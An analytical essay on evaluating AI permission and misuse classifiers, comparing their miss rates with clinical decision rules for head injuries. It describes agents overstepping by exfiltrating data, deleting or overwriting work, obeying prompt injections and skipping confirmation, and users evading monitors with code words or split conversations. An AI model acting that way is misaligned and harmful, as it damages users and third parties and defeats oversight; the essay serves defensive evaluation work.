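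Some harms only appear across several steps. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for condensing long agent transcripts so a model can check them for danger, found that most misses involved risk spread over the sequence. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and send a summary to an outside address ten steps later. The unit can still be the action that sends the data, but the labeler needs to see the earlier steps. For misuse, the right unit may be the account, since a user can split a dangerous project into conversations that each look innocent.

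The tester has to decide how long after an action to keep checking for harm. An agent can schedule a job today that deletes files next week, and this will look harmless if the tester inspects the system as soon as the command finishes. Without a time limit, though, the test would never end, because someone might misuse a leaked password years later. Bernstein and colleagues followed their mammography patients for at least a year. For coding agents, a company might keep checking for as long as it keeps backups, since lost data becomes much harder to recover after that.

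**Authorization.** The definition must state how specific a user's consent has to be. Under Anthropic's policy, everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of side effects, also allows a little implied consent. An agent may mark an email as read if it also replies to, forwards, archives, deletes or moves that email, but it may not create or change a calendar entry unless the task explicitly authorizes the change.

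Users sometimes authorize harm to other people, so their consent can't excuse every action. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the company. Users who want to take these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### A complete target outcome

A company that uses a permission classifier like auto mode's could write its target outcome as follows:

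An action is one tool call, together with everything the call sets running. It counts whether or not it reaches the classifier. An action is harmful if it meets three conditions. First, running it on the system as it stood when the agent proposed it would, within 30 days, destroy, corrupt or disclose data, interrupt a service, or weaken a security control. Second, a person would need more than an hour to undo the effect, or could not undo it. Third, the user had not already authorized that effect on that target. The third condition does not apply to sending secrets outside the company, which can be harmful even if the user authorized it.

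Another company might choose periods other than the hour and the 30 days. The definition includes the sentence about reaching the classifier so that the company can also measure coverage. If the definition left out file edits because the classifier never receives them, a test could show full coverage even while those edits did damage.

Working through examples before the test helps to find gaps in the wording.

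| Action | Harmful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "clean up the PR", and the agent permanently overwrites a colleague's work | Yes | The user didn't authorize that effect |
| The agent deletes a temporary file that it can rebuild in a minute | No | Undoing it takes less than an hour |
| The user names an old database table and tells the agent to delete it | No | The user authorized the effect and the target |
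| The agent edits a project file, and a live system then deletes customers' data | Yes | The edit counts even though it skips the classifier |
| The agent schedules a job that will erase the only copy of the security logs next week | Yes | The effect falls within 30 days |
| The user asks the agent to post a company password on a public site | Yes | Authorization doesn't excuse this |

### Easier labels that replace the outcome

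Establishing what an action would have done takes work, so testers often label something easier and treat it as the outcome.

One such label is a violation of the written policy. An action can match a blocking rule and still be benign, so Anthropic's policy includes exceptions for actions such as installing software that the project already lists. Harm can also occur without a violation. The original policy allowed the agent to upload code to the branch it was working on. Anthropic later had the classifier check whether the destination was public, because uploading to a public destination could leak the code. A tester who labelled cases by the original policy could have counted a leak as harmless. A classifier following the same policy would probably have cleared the leak too, and the test would have recorded that decision as correct.

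A test of a misuse filter can end up measuring whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic instead of whether it gives dangerous help. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared a language model's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The model labelled 43 safe answers as unsafe. All 43 began with a refusal and then gave harmless information about the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. In *TRACE*, words such as "disarm" and "webshell" (a program for controlling a web server remotely) similarly caused false alarms, while many of the dangerous transcripts contained no alarming language.

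For coding agents, the number of changes that developers later revert is a poor measure of harm. Developers revert plenty of harmless code because it is slow or because a colleague prefers another approach. The count also leaves out most harm to databases, services and other people, including some of the worst damage. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, there is no code change to undo, and if nobody notices a weakened security setting, it stays in place.

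### Mild events that hide grave ones

The target outcome above covers everything from an hour's lost work to a stolen password. Medical researchers call an outcome that counts several kinds of event together a composite outcome. They use composites so that a trial can record enough events with fewer patients, but the most common event can determine the result.

*Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* reports that 129 clots below the knee accounted for most of the difference between treatments in the CRISTAL trial, which counted several kinds of blood clot. Death is usually the rarest event in a heart trial's composite outcome, and *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* notes that it also tends to show the smallest treatment effect. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* gives the example of EMPA-KIDNEY, where a kidney disease drug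 reduced the rate of the composite outcome, worsening kidney disease or death from heart disease, by 28%. The estimated reduction in death from heart disease alone was 16%, and the data were compatible with anything from a 40% reduction to a 19% increase.

The same thing can happen with a classifier. Suppose 190 of the imaginary company's 200 harmful cases each waste someone's afternoon, and the other ten each destroy a production database. A classifier that flags 160 of the mild cases and none of the severe ones has a sensitivity of 80%, and so does one that flags 150 mild cases and all ten severe ones.

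Counting whole sessions can also hide serious events. Many heart trials count only each patient's first event. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* reports that in one of them, EMPEROR-Preserved, this left out 148 deaths from heart disease, 32% of the total, because those patients had already been in hospital for heart failure. Similarly, if a tester marks a session as harmful when the agent overwrites a draft, and stops there, the tester won't count the agent's deletion of a database an hour later.

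The physician Victor Montori and his colleagues proposed that the parts of a composite outcome should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to treatment, as *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* recounts. Overwritten drafts and destroyed databases don't matter equally, and they almost certainly don't occur equally often. A company can still use a broad target outcome, but it should report the number of harmful cases and the number missed at each level of severity. There may be too few grave cases to give a precise rate, but reporting "two of six missed" is still better than obscuring those misses by combining them with a hundred mild cases.

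### Fixed rules, expert panels and follow-up

In a simulation, researchers can write down in advance what the agent may do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague instructions to coding agents, compares the state of the system before and after each run with a handwritten safe outcome, so no person or model has to interpret the result. Labels based on recorded actions can agree closely with human judgement. In *ASEval* (2026), which tests agents for security failures, such labels matched a human annotator's on 193 of 200 runs.

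Someone still has to write the rule, and it may be wrong. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of agent defences, labels an action as allowed if the task requires it and as denied if its effect falls outside the task. The benchmark it builds on can confirm a label only when the action is identical to a known attack or to a step in the reference solution. The other labels depend on the researchers' own rule. Real traffic doesn't come with a list of permitted actions.

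A company can instead ask experts to label real cases. The experts need to see the user's messages and the state of the system, but they shouldn't know what the classifier decided, because that could sway them. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how phrasing affects model safety, two safety experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 on 270 answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

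In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 model answers, settled their disagreements by discussion, and classed 108 answers as ambiguous. The set deliberately included many answers on which automatic graders disagreed, so ordinary traffic should contain a smaller share of ambiguous ones. Leaving ambiguous answers out of the test makes the classifier look better than it is, because it has to decide those cases in use. Reporting performance twice, with the ambiguous answers counted first as harmful and then as harmless, shows how much they affect the results.

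For a permission classifier, a panel can estimate the damage from a command but may not know what the user meant. The tester can ask the user afterwards, once someone has explained what the command would do.

Follow-up replaces an expert's prediction with what happened. In the 1994 trial of the ankle rules, doctors contacted patients about ten days after the visit. Of those sent home without an X-ray, 5% had one later, the same share as among patients whose first X-ray had shown no fracture. A company could similarly check, a month after an agent's action, whether anyone had restored a backup or used an exposed password. Such a check finds only harm that leaves a trace. It also can't show what a blocked action would have done, unless the company runs the action on a copy of the system.

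### Users' own approvals

Companies already record which requests users approve or refuse, so these decisions are convenient labels. OpenAI used them to estimate how often Auto-review refuses legitimate requests, but they are much less suitable for counting misses.

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. A classifier that approved every request would therefore agree with users 97% of the time. Users' refusals aren't a reliable sample of harmful actions, because users also refuse requests when they have changed their minds or want the work done another way. If users refused 3% of the imaginary company's 1,000,000 cases, they would refuse 30,000, but only 200 of the cases are harmful.

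These labels can be misleading. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused 143 of these commands and approved 910. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved.

If Anthropic had used the testers' decisions as labels, those 800 correct blocks would have counted as false alarms. Auto mode would have agreed with the labels on 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23%, while a classifier that approved everything would have agreed on 86%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But even users several times more careful would have mislabelled many of the commands.

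### Language models as graders

A language model can label far more cases than a human panel, and many safety studies now use one as a grader. The table below lists several that have compared the grader with people, including *SARSteer* and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. Among the others, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, and *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that divide a harmful picture into pieces.

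| Study | Cases | Harmless cases labelled harmful | Harmful cases labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 375 | 8.9% | 7.9% |

Two of the studies publish lower rates than these because they wrongly divide the misses by all answers instead of only the unsafe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed violations out of 270 answers. Its other figures imply that only about 195 answers were unsafe, so the grader missed about 13% of them. *SARSteer* divides its three misses by 500 answers, of which 186 were unsafe.

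In *SARSteer* and *Remembering More, Risking More*, the graders' false alarms far outnumbered their misses. In the other two studies, misses outnumbered false alarms, by 26 to about ten in one and 19 to 12 in the other. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, also found more misses than false alarms for three of its graders, by about twenty to one in the most lopsided case. One grader's built-in safety filter blocked it from judging many of the cases that contained violations, so a tester who discards unlabeled cases will remove a disproportionate share of the harmful ones.

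Some comparisons are more favourable to model graders. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 97.6% of 250 runs by computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two language models agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, although it tested only 80 examples. These results suggest that a good grader can match an individual human rater when the cases resemble those used to check it.

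Graders are less reliable on unfamiliar material. When *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed only the style of a model's answers, one grader's false negative rate rose by as much as 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on answers produced by attacks on several models and found that many did little better than chance. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) ran two graders on more than five million answers and found that their verdicts differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. It recommends having a person check about 100 examples whenever the attack or the defence changes. Many of the graders in these studies are older models. Newer ones may make fewer errors, but a developer can only find out by testing them on its own cases.

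### Graders that share the classifier's mistakes

If a tester uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels, every case it clears counts as harmless, so its measured sensitivity is 100% by definition. Using a grader built on a similar model with similar instructions can have nearly the same effect.

The imaginary company's classifier flags 160 of 200 harmful cases and clears the other 40, so its true sensitivity is 80%. A grader that found 36 of those 40 would put the sensitivity at 160 out of 196, or 82%. A grader that shared most of the classifier's misjudgements might find only ten, which would raise the estimate to 160 out of 170, or 94%. That grader could still have an excellent record on ordinary test cases, because its weakness is concentrated in the cases that the classifier also gets wrong.

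This is a realistic concern for auto mode because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent. A second model that interprets consent the same way would label those actions as authorized, so the misses would not be counted.

Anthropic's study of its users' sessions may have this problem. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, scoring both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The announcement doesn't name the grading model or report a comparison with human labels. If the grading model and auto mode's classifier judge consent in the same way, the grading model would miss some of the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed, and the 2.4% would be too low. The 6.3%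 would be less affected because a person decided which actions to allow in those sessions.

A grader from another company may share fewer of the classifier's errors, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Giving the grader information that the classifier lacked helps more. Ji and colleagues gave their grader a list of the targets each user had authorized, so it could compare an action with the list instead of inferring what the user meant.

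### A grader that is right 99.9% of the time

Even a grader whose errors are independent and very rare can make a count of missed cases badly wrong. The imaginary company cleared 990,000 cases, of which 40 were harmful. Suppose the company has a language model grade all of them, and the model finds every harmful case and correctly grades about 99.9% of the harmless ones. This model is far more accurate than any grader in the table above, although those studies used harder cases than ordinary traffic.

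The grader wrongly labels 0.1% of the 989,960 harmless cases as harmful, which is about 990 false alarms. Adding the 40 real misses gives 1,030 reported misses, of which less than 4% are real. A company that treated these labels as correct would calculate a sensitivity of 160 out of 1,190, or 13%, for a classifier that catches 80% of harmful cases. For half the reported misses to be real, the grader would have to label about 99.996% of harmless cases correctly, which would reduce the false alarms to 40.

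Subtracting the expected false alarms would work only if the company knew the grader's error rate almost exactly. Suppose people check the grader on 10,000 harmless cases and find ten errors. The measured error rate is 0.1%, but given chance variation, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Among the cleared cases, that means between roughly 500 and 1,800 false alarms. The difference of about 1,300 is more than thirty times the 40 misses the company is trying to count.

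The company can instead have people read the 1,030 cases the grader picked out. This takes about a tenth of the effort its reviewers already spend each month on the 10,000 flagged cases, and careful reviewers will dismiss nearly all the false alarms. But they will not see any harmful case that the grader labelled harmless. Real graders make such errors, probably more often on cleared cases than on ordinary test sets, because one model has already missed every harmful case in that group.

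## What changes when the outcome is broader or narrower

Severe harm is rare, so developers often test a classifier on harmful cases of every severity and hope that the result holds for the severe ones. Sometimes they report only the most severe categories. Either way, the result can be badly wrong for the outcome that matters, even if every label is correct.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

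Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful cases, of which 50 are severe and 950 are mild. The classifier's sensitivity for the whole set is the average of its sensitivities for the two groups, weighted by the size of each group:

broad sensitivity = w × sensitivity for severe cases + (1 − w) × sensitivity for mild cases

Here w is the share of the harmful cases that are severe, which is 0.05. Miss rates average in the same way:

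broad miss rate = w × miss rate for severe cases + (1 − w) × miss rate for mild cases

The last term can't be less than zero. Dropping it and dividing by w gives an upper limit:

miss rate for severe cases ≤ broad miss rate ÷ w

If 50 of 1,000 harmful cases are severe, a classifier with 95% sensitivity could flag all 950 mild cases and clear all 50 severe ones. The maximum miss rate for severe cases is the overall miss rate divided by the proportion of cases that are severe, which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.05, or 100%. To guarantee that the classifier misses at most a tenth of the severe cases, the overall miss rate would have to be 0.5% or less. If only five of the 1,000 cases were severe, it would have to be 0.05% or less.

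A broad test puts an upper limit on the number of severe cases a classifier misses, even when it can't limit the share of severe cases missed. If a classifier clears 50 harmful cases, it clears at most 50 severe ones. The false omission rate for harmful cases is also an upper limit on the rate for severe ones, because both rates divide by all cleared cases. At setting A, about 0.004% of the imaginary company's cleared cases are harmful, so no more than about 0.004% are severely harmful. But if the company has ten severe cases a month, the classifier could clear all ten without exceeding that limit.

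A classifier's sensitivity to the narrow outcome also doesn't determine its sensitivity to the broad one. A classifier that flags all 50 severe cases might flag all of the 950 mild ones or none of them, so its broad sensitivity could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. For example, a developer who tests only on database deletions doesn't learn how often the classifier catches overwritten drafts.

The limit describes the worst case, and real classifiers often do better because severe cases tend to be easier to recognize. Testing can show whether they are easier in a particular setting, and doctors have tested this thoroughly for head injuries.

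### Two rules for head injuries

Ian Stiell's team, which developed the Ottawa ankle rules, also wrote the Canadian CT Head Rule for deciding which patients with a minor head injury need a CT scan. An injury counts as minor if the patient scores 13 to 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 means fully alert. Under the rule, patients get a scan if they meet any of seven criteria, including repeated vomiting, signs of a skull fracture and being 65 or older. The New Orleans Criteria also have seven items, but they include any headache and any visible injury above the collarbones, so many more people meet them.

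JAMA published two comparisons of the rules in the same issue. *Comparison of the Canadian CT Head Rule and the New Orleans Criteria* (2005), by Stiell's team, compared them on 1,822 Canadian patients with a score of 15. *External validation of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (2005) compared them on 3,181 Dutch patients with scores of 13 to 15. Some of the Dutch patients had never lost consciousness, so the researchers added criteria to both rules to fit this wider group. Marion Smits, the lead author of the Dutch study, gives the full counts in *Imaging in Minor Head Injury*.

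| Outcome | Patients who had it | Canadian rule: sensitivity | Canadian rule: specificity | New Orleans: sensitivity | New Orleans: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: need for neurosurgery | 8 | 100% | 76.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Canada: clinically important injury | 97 | 100% | 50.6% | 100% | 12.7% |
| Netherlands: neurosurgery | 17 | 100% | 37.5% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Netherlands: clinically important finding | 243 | 87.2% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
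| Netherlands: any injury visible on the scan | 312 | 85.0% | 39.7% | 99.4% | 3.2% |

Compared with scanning everyone, the Canadian rule would have avoided 47.9% of scans in Canada and 37.3% in the Netherlands. The New Orleans Criteria would have avoided 12.0% and 3.0%.

The Canadian rule is clearly better if the outcome to rule out is the need for neurosurgery. Neither rule missed anyone who needed an operation, and in the Netherlands the Canadian rule avoided about twelve times as many scans. But if the outcome is any injury visible on the scan, the Canadian rule missed 47 patients and the New Orleans Criteria missed two. The New Orleans Criteria would have caught 46 of the 47, 41 because of a visible injury above the collarbones and five because of a headache.

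The upper limit from the weighted average would have given a Dutch doctor little reassurance about the Canadian rule. The rule missed 15% of the 312 patients with a visible injury, and 17 of the 312 (5.4%) had surgery. The limit is 0.15 ÷ 0.054, which is more than 1, so the rule could have missed all 17. Only a separate count shows that it missed none. The broad result is more useful for the New Orleans Criteria, which missed two patients in all and therefore at most two of the 17.

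The rule's sensitivity for "clinically important" injury was 100% in Canada and 87.2% in the Netherlands, perhaps partly because the phrase meant different things in the two studies. Ebell writes in *Computed Tomography After Minor Head Injury* (2006) that it generally means a brain finding that would normally require a hospital stay and neurological follow-up. In the Netherlands, Smits counted any injury inside the skull, as well as depressed skull fractures. The patients also differed, and her team adjusted some of the rule's criteria, though she argues that these changes should have raised its sensitivity. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed.

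Linear skull fractures alone can account for at most 16 of the 47 Dutch patients whom the Canadian rule missed. The other 31 had a clinically important finding, which Smits defines to exclude isolated linear fractures. Her counts therefore don't support Ebell's attribution of much of the lower Dutch sensitivity to linear fractures, which the rule was never meant to detect.

### A larger test of the severe outcome

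Catching all 17 surgical patients is weak evidence, because the true sensitivity could still have been as low as 82%. Surgery is also an awkward outcome, because the threshold for operating varies between surgeons and countries. *External validation of computed tomography decision rules for minor head injury* (Foks, van den Brand and colleagues, 2018) instead counted potential neurosurgical lesions, meaning injuries on the scan that could lead to surgery or death. Among 4,557 Dutch patients, 74 had such a lesion, and 18 of those had surgery within 30 days.

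Foks and colleagues compared the two older rules with the British NICE guideline and a Dutch rule called CHIP. They estimated that 407 patients had an injury of any kind, including 23 who were not scanned. The third column below shows the maximum number of potential neurosurgical lesions each rule could have missed, based only on how many injuries of any kind it missed.

| Rule | Any injury missed, of 407 | Most severe misses possible, of 74 | Severe misses found, of 74 | Scans avoided |
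|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.1% |
| CHIP | 24 | 24 | 2 | 20.2% |
| Canadian | 80 | 74 | 9 | 42.0% |
| NICE | 112 | 74 | 11 | 57.9% |

Every rule did better on the severe lesions than on injuries in general. The Canadian rule missed nine of the 74 severe lesions, but would have missed about 15 if it had missed them at the same rate as injuries overall. Serious head injuries tend to produce the kinds of symptoms the rules check for.

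In 2005 the Canadian rule caught every patient who needed surgery in both countries, but it later missed 12% of the potential neurosurgical lesions. Foks and colleagues cite a cost-effectiveness analysis in which a rule needs at least 97% sensitivity for these lesions to be worth using instead of scanning everyone. Only CHIP and the New Orleans Criteria meet that threshold. Going by the 2005 results, a hospital that wants to rule out the need for surgery would choose the Canadian rule. One that wants to rule out lesions that might need surgery would choose CHIP, and one that can't accept missing even small injuries would choose the New Orleans Criteria and scan nearly everyone.

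### OpenAI's results on prompt injections

Auto-review's recall on synthetic prompt injections was 99.3% in three selected categories but 90.2% overall. Trębacz and colleagues list the three categories as remote code execution (running the attacker's code), stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. OpenAI put the 99.3% in its main results table and the 90.2% in a footnote.

The 90.2% is a weighted average of the 99.3% and the recall on the other categories, which include destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases each category has, so the recall on the others could be almost anything below 90.2%:

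| Share of test cases in the three categories | Implied recall on the other categories |
|---|---|
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 8% |

The 99.3% is also an average. If stolen secrets made up a small part of the three categories, Auto-review could have missed many of them without lowering the combined figure much.

OpenAI says that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to refuse, which is plausible. A category such as data tampering can include changes that nobody would mind, and a synthetic test may well label some trivial actions as attacks. A reviewer that refused all such changes would interrupt users for little benefit.

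There are two reasons for doubt. First, Trębacz and colleagues list deleting data among the harms that Auto-review should block, so a set of destructive deletions can't be unimportant as a whole. Second, they also list following instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. An agent does this whenever a prompt injection succeeds, whatever action it then takes. Even a trivial action may matter if it shows an attacker that the agent will obey.

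The explanation also covers only the misses, and excusing misses without rechecking the caught cases inflates the recall. Suppose Auto-review caught 902 of 1,000 test cases, and researchers decided that 78 of the 98 misses were too minor to count. Dropping those 78 would raise the recall from 90.2% to 97.8% (902 of 922). But the caught cases presumably include minor ones too. If the same share of them were minor, only about 184 would remain, and the recall would be 184 of 204, or 90.2% again. The minor cases that Auto-review caught would also become false alarms.

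So severity explains the gap only if the missed cases were milder than the caught ones. OpenAI could check this by having people grade the severity of all the test cases without knowing which ones Auto-review missed. Until someone does that, we won't know the recall for serious prompt injections, because the 99.3% figure is for three chosen categories and the 90.2% figure is for prompt injections as OpenAI originally labelled them.

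### The same pattern in requests for confirmation

OpenAI also trains some of its models to ask the user before they buy something, send an email or take another action with lasting effects. A model that decides not to ask clears its own action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company's web-browsing agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it. Among critical actions, the rate was 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI says that the 91.0% is too low because of limitations in the evaluation. This is another explanation that it gave after looking at the failures.

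OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports each critical category separately, which shows differences that a buyer could not see from the general score. Sol, the largest model in that family, and Luna, the smallest, both have a general score of 93%. On financial transactions, Luna scores 100% and Sol 98%, so Sol failed to ask first in about one transaction in 50. The card gives no sample sizes, and the difference may be due to chance.

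### Using a broad outcome on purpose

A developer can also choose a broad outcome as a safety margin. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse have used two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and clears it if it isn't. A slower model then checks the remaining conversations for dangerous content.

The first tier only has to recognize that a conversation concerns viruses to pass it on, which takes less judgement than the second tier's task of recognizing that the answer would help someone make a weapon. The extra flags use only computing time because another model reviews them. People couldn't keep up if they had to read every conversation about biology.

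This works if dangerous conversations fall within the topic and the first tier recognizes them at least as well as it recognizes ordinary ones. Both assumptions can fail. A request for help deceiving a laboratory supplier about who the buyer is may contain no biology. Unlike students asking about homework, people who want dangerous help also have a reason to disguise the subject, for example with code words, so their conversations may look the least like biology.

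Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 20,000 are about biology and 20 of those are dangerous. Its first tier has 98% recall on the topic, so it clears 400 conversations about biology. If it misses dangerous ones at the same rate, it will clear fewer than one of the 20 on average. But dangerous conversations are only 0.1% of the topic, so all 20 could be among the 400 without changing the topic recall. The topic recall would have to be at least 99.995% to guarantee, on its own, that the first tier clears no more than one dangerous conversation.

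Now suppose that ten of the 20 dangerous users disguise their requests, and the first tier clears six of these and passes on the other 14 dangerous conversations. Its recall on the topic can still be 98%, since these are only six of its 400 misses, but its recall on dangerous conversations is 70%. As with coverage, the two stages' rates multiply, so if the second tier catches 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives, the system catches 63% of all dangerous conversations (70% × 90%).

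A tester who used the topic recall instead of the 70% would get 88%. The developer therefore has to run dangerous conversations, including disguised ones, through the first tier and count how many it clears. Thousands of ordinary biology questions can't replace the dangerous conversations. Testing the second tier only on conversations that the first tier passed on to it isn't enough either, because that test leaves out every case the first tier cleared.

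OpenAI has since added activation classifiers for Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, according to its GPT-5.6 card. They monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive domains and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. They might be harder to fool with code words, since the model has to work out what the words mean in order to answer. The card also says that OpenAI scans "certain conversations" for unsafe output. Whatever process chooses those conversations clears all the others, so OpenAI also needs to know that process's recall on dangerous cases.

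### Spectrum effects

Two tests can use the same outcome and the same classifier and still produce very different miss rates. A miss rate is an average over the harmful cases in a test, and each test has its own mix of cases that are easy or hard to recognize. The physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look much better in a study than in practice if the study doesn't include the full range of patients. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect.

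After a reader of the Dutch head-injury study asked about milder cases, Smits calculated the Canadian rule's sensitivity for 1,473 of the study's patients who were fully alert, had no neurological deficit and weren't taking anticoagulants. Of these, 87 had a clinically important finding, and the rule flagged 77.0% of them. Its sensitivity for all 243 patients with such a finding was 87.2%, which implies about 93% for the other 156. Many of the 156 were easy to flag because reduced alertness is one of the rule's criteria. A hospital that used the rule mainly for alert patients should expect it to miss nearly a quarter of these findings rather than an eighth.

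Age changes the mix as well. *Evaluation of Clinical Characteristics and CT Decision Rules in Elderly Patients* (Coffeng, Foks and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,310 patients aged 60 or over. They lost consciousness less often than younger patients (17% against 32%) but had injuries inside the skull more often (13% against 10%). Without its age criterion, the Canadian rule caught only 60.1% of the older patients who had such an injury. The full rule would have caught more because it flags everyone aged 65 or over. The remaining criteria mostly look for symptoms or a violent accident, so they miss many older patients, whose injuries often come from a simple fall and produce few symptoms.

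Even the ranking of the two rules can change between groups of patients. *Prediction value of the Canadian CT head rule* (2013) found that the Canadian rule caught 95% of clinically significant findings and the New Orleans Criteria only 86%, the reverse of the Dutch ranking. In Kimoto, Ogura and colleagues' *External validation and extended application of four clinical decision rules* (2026), which studied patients in Japan with a median age of 71, the New Orleans Criteria were ahead again, 95.8% to 91.1%. Differences in definitions and in how doctors applied the rules may explain some of this variation.

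### How 17% and 81% can both be correct

A different mix of harmful actions could also explain why auto mode missed 17% in Anthropic's test and 81% in the independent test by Ji and colleagues. Suppose there are only two kinds of harmful action. In one kind, the agent obviously does something that the user never asked for, and auto mode misses 9% of these. In the other, the agent does what the user asked but to the wrong target, and auto mode misses 89%. A test in which 90% of the harmful actions are of the obvious kind would find a miss rate of 17%:

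0.90 × 9% + 0.10 × 89% = 17%

With the proportions reversed, it would find 81%:

0.10 × 9% + 0.90 × 89% = 81%

The 9% and 89% are invented, and other combinations would fit equally well. The calculation shows that the two results are compatible, not that either is accurate. Part of the real gap comes from the file edits that never reached the classifier.

The mix of harmful actions also affects the overall miss rate within the independent test. Auto mode missed 78 of the 84 harmful actions in the file-deletion task (92.9%) and 37 of the 58 in the other three tasks (64%), which is 81% overall. If file deletions had made up a tenth of the harmful actions, with the same miss rates, the overall figure would have been about 67%.

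A company can use the same calculation to predict auto mode's miss rate on its own traffic if the test reports a miss rate for each kind of action and the company knows roughly how common each kind is in its own work. The categories also have to be narrow enough. If "file deletion" covers deleting both a single temporary file and a whole storage bucket, the company's mix of deletions may differ from the test's, and reweighting won't correct for that.

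The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless cases. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions in Anthropic's test and 31.9% of the harmless actions that reached the classifier in the independent test. Much of Anthropic's set was presumably routine work, while the independent researchers wrote their requests so that harmless and harmful actions would look alike.

### Sample size, threshold and review load

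Even if broad results can't be trusted for severe outcomes, developers may not find enough severe cases to test on those alone. Smits wanted at least 100 patients with the main outcome. Her team chose any injury visible on the scan, which meant recruiting at least 1,250 patients, and reported surgery separately. With surgery as the main outcome, they would have needed nearly 19,000 patients at the rate of surgery they found.

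A stricter standard requires far more cases. In *Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS)*, Mower, Gupta and colleagues (2017) set out to show that another head-injury rule had a sensitivity for serious injury above 99.0%, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Even a rule that misses nothing must be tested on about 370 serious injuries to meet that standard. At the Dutch rates, collecting 370 cases would take about 4,800 patients if the outcome is a clinically important finding and 69,000 if it is surgery. The imaginary company has 200 harmful cases a month, of which ten are severe. Even if it could find every one, it would need about two months to collect 370 harmful cases and about three years to collect 370 severe ones.

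A developer can partly avoid this problem by writing synthetic severe cases, as OpenAI did, but then the developer's choices determine the mix of cases. The result is precise for those cases but may not apply to real ones.

The choice of outcome also affects where the developer sets the threshold, and therefore how much review the classifier saves. Stiell's team built this choice into the Canadian rule, in which five of the seven criteria mark a high risk and the other two (a dangerous accident and long amnesia) mark a medium risk. All seven criteria together sent 52.1% of the Canadian patients for a scan, so the full rule's specificity for surgery couldn't have been above about 48%. The study reports 76.3%, so it must have used only the high-risk criteria for that outcome. Using those five alone would have avoided about 76% of scans instead of 48%, and in this study would still have caught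 all eight patients who needed surgery. Doctors who also want to catch injuries that need only observation have to use all seven criteria and accept the extra scans.

The table below gives the usual effects of each mismatch between the test and the outcome that matters. "Broader" means the test counted mild cases as well as the severe ones of interest, and "narrower" means it left out some kinds of harm that matter.

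| | Test outcome too broad | Test outcome too narrow | Right outcome, different mix of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured misses | The mild cases dominate the miss rate, which may be far above or below the rate for severe cases | The count leaves out every miss outside the narrow outcome | The miss rate moves towards the rate for whichever kind of case is most common in the test |
| Prevalence | Too high | Too low | Can be correct even though the mix is wrong |
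| Sample size | The tester collects enough harmful cases quickly, but few are severe | Harmful cases take a long time to find, so estimates are imprecise | More cases from the same source make the estimate more precise but no more relevant |
| Threshold | Often lower than severe cases require, but too high if severe cases are harder to recognize than mild ones | Often too high to catch the other kinds of harm | Too high if real cases are harder to recognize than those in the test |
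| Review load | Usually higher than necessary, because reviewers also receive mild cases | Usually lower, because the classifier clears harm that the test didn't count | Differs from the test's estimate if the harmless cases differ too |

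## Estimating how many harmful cases were cleared

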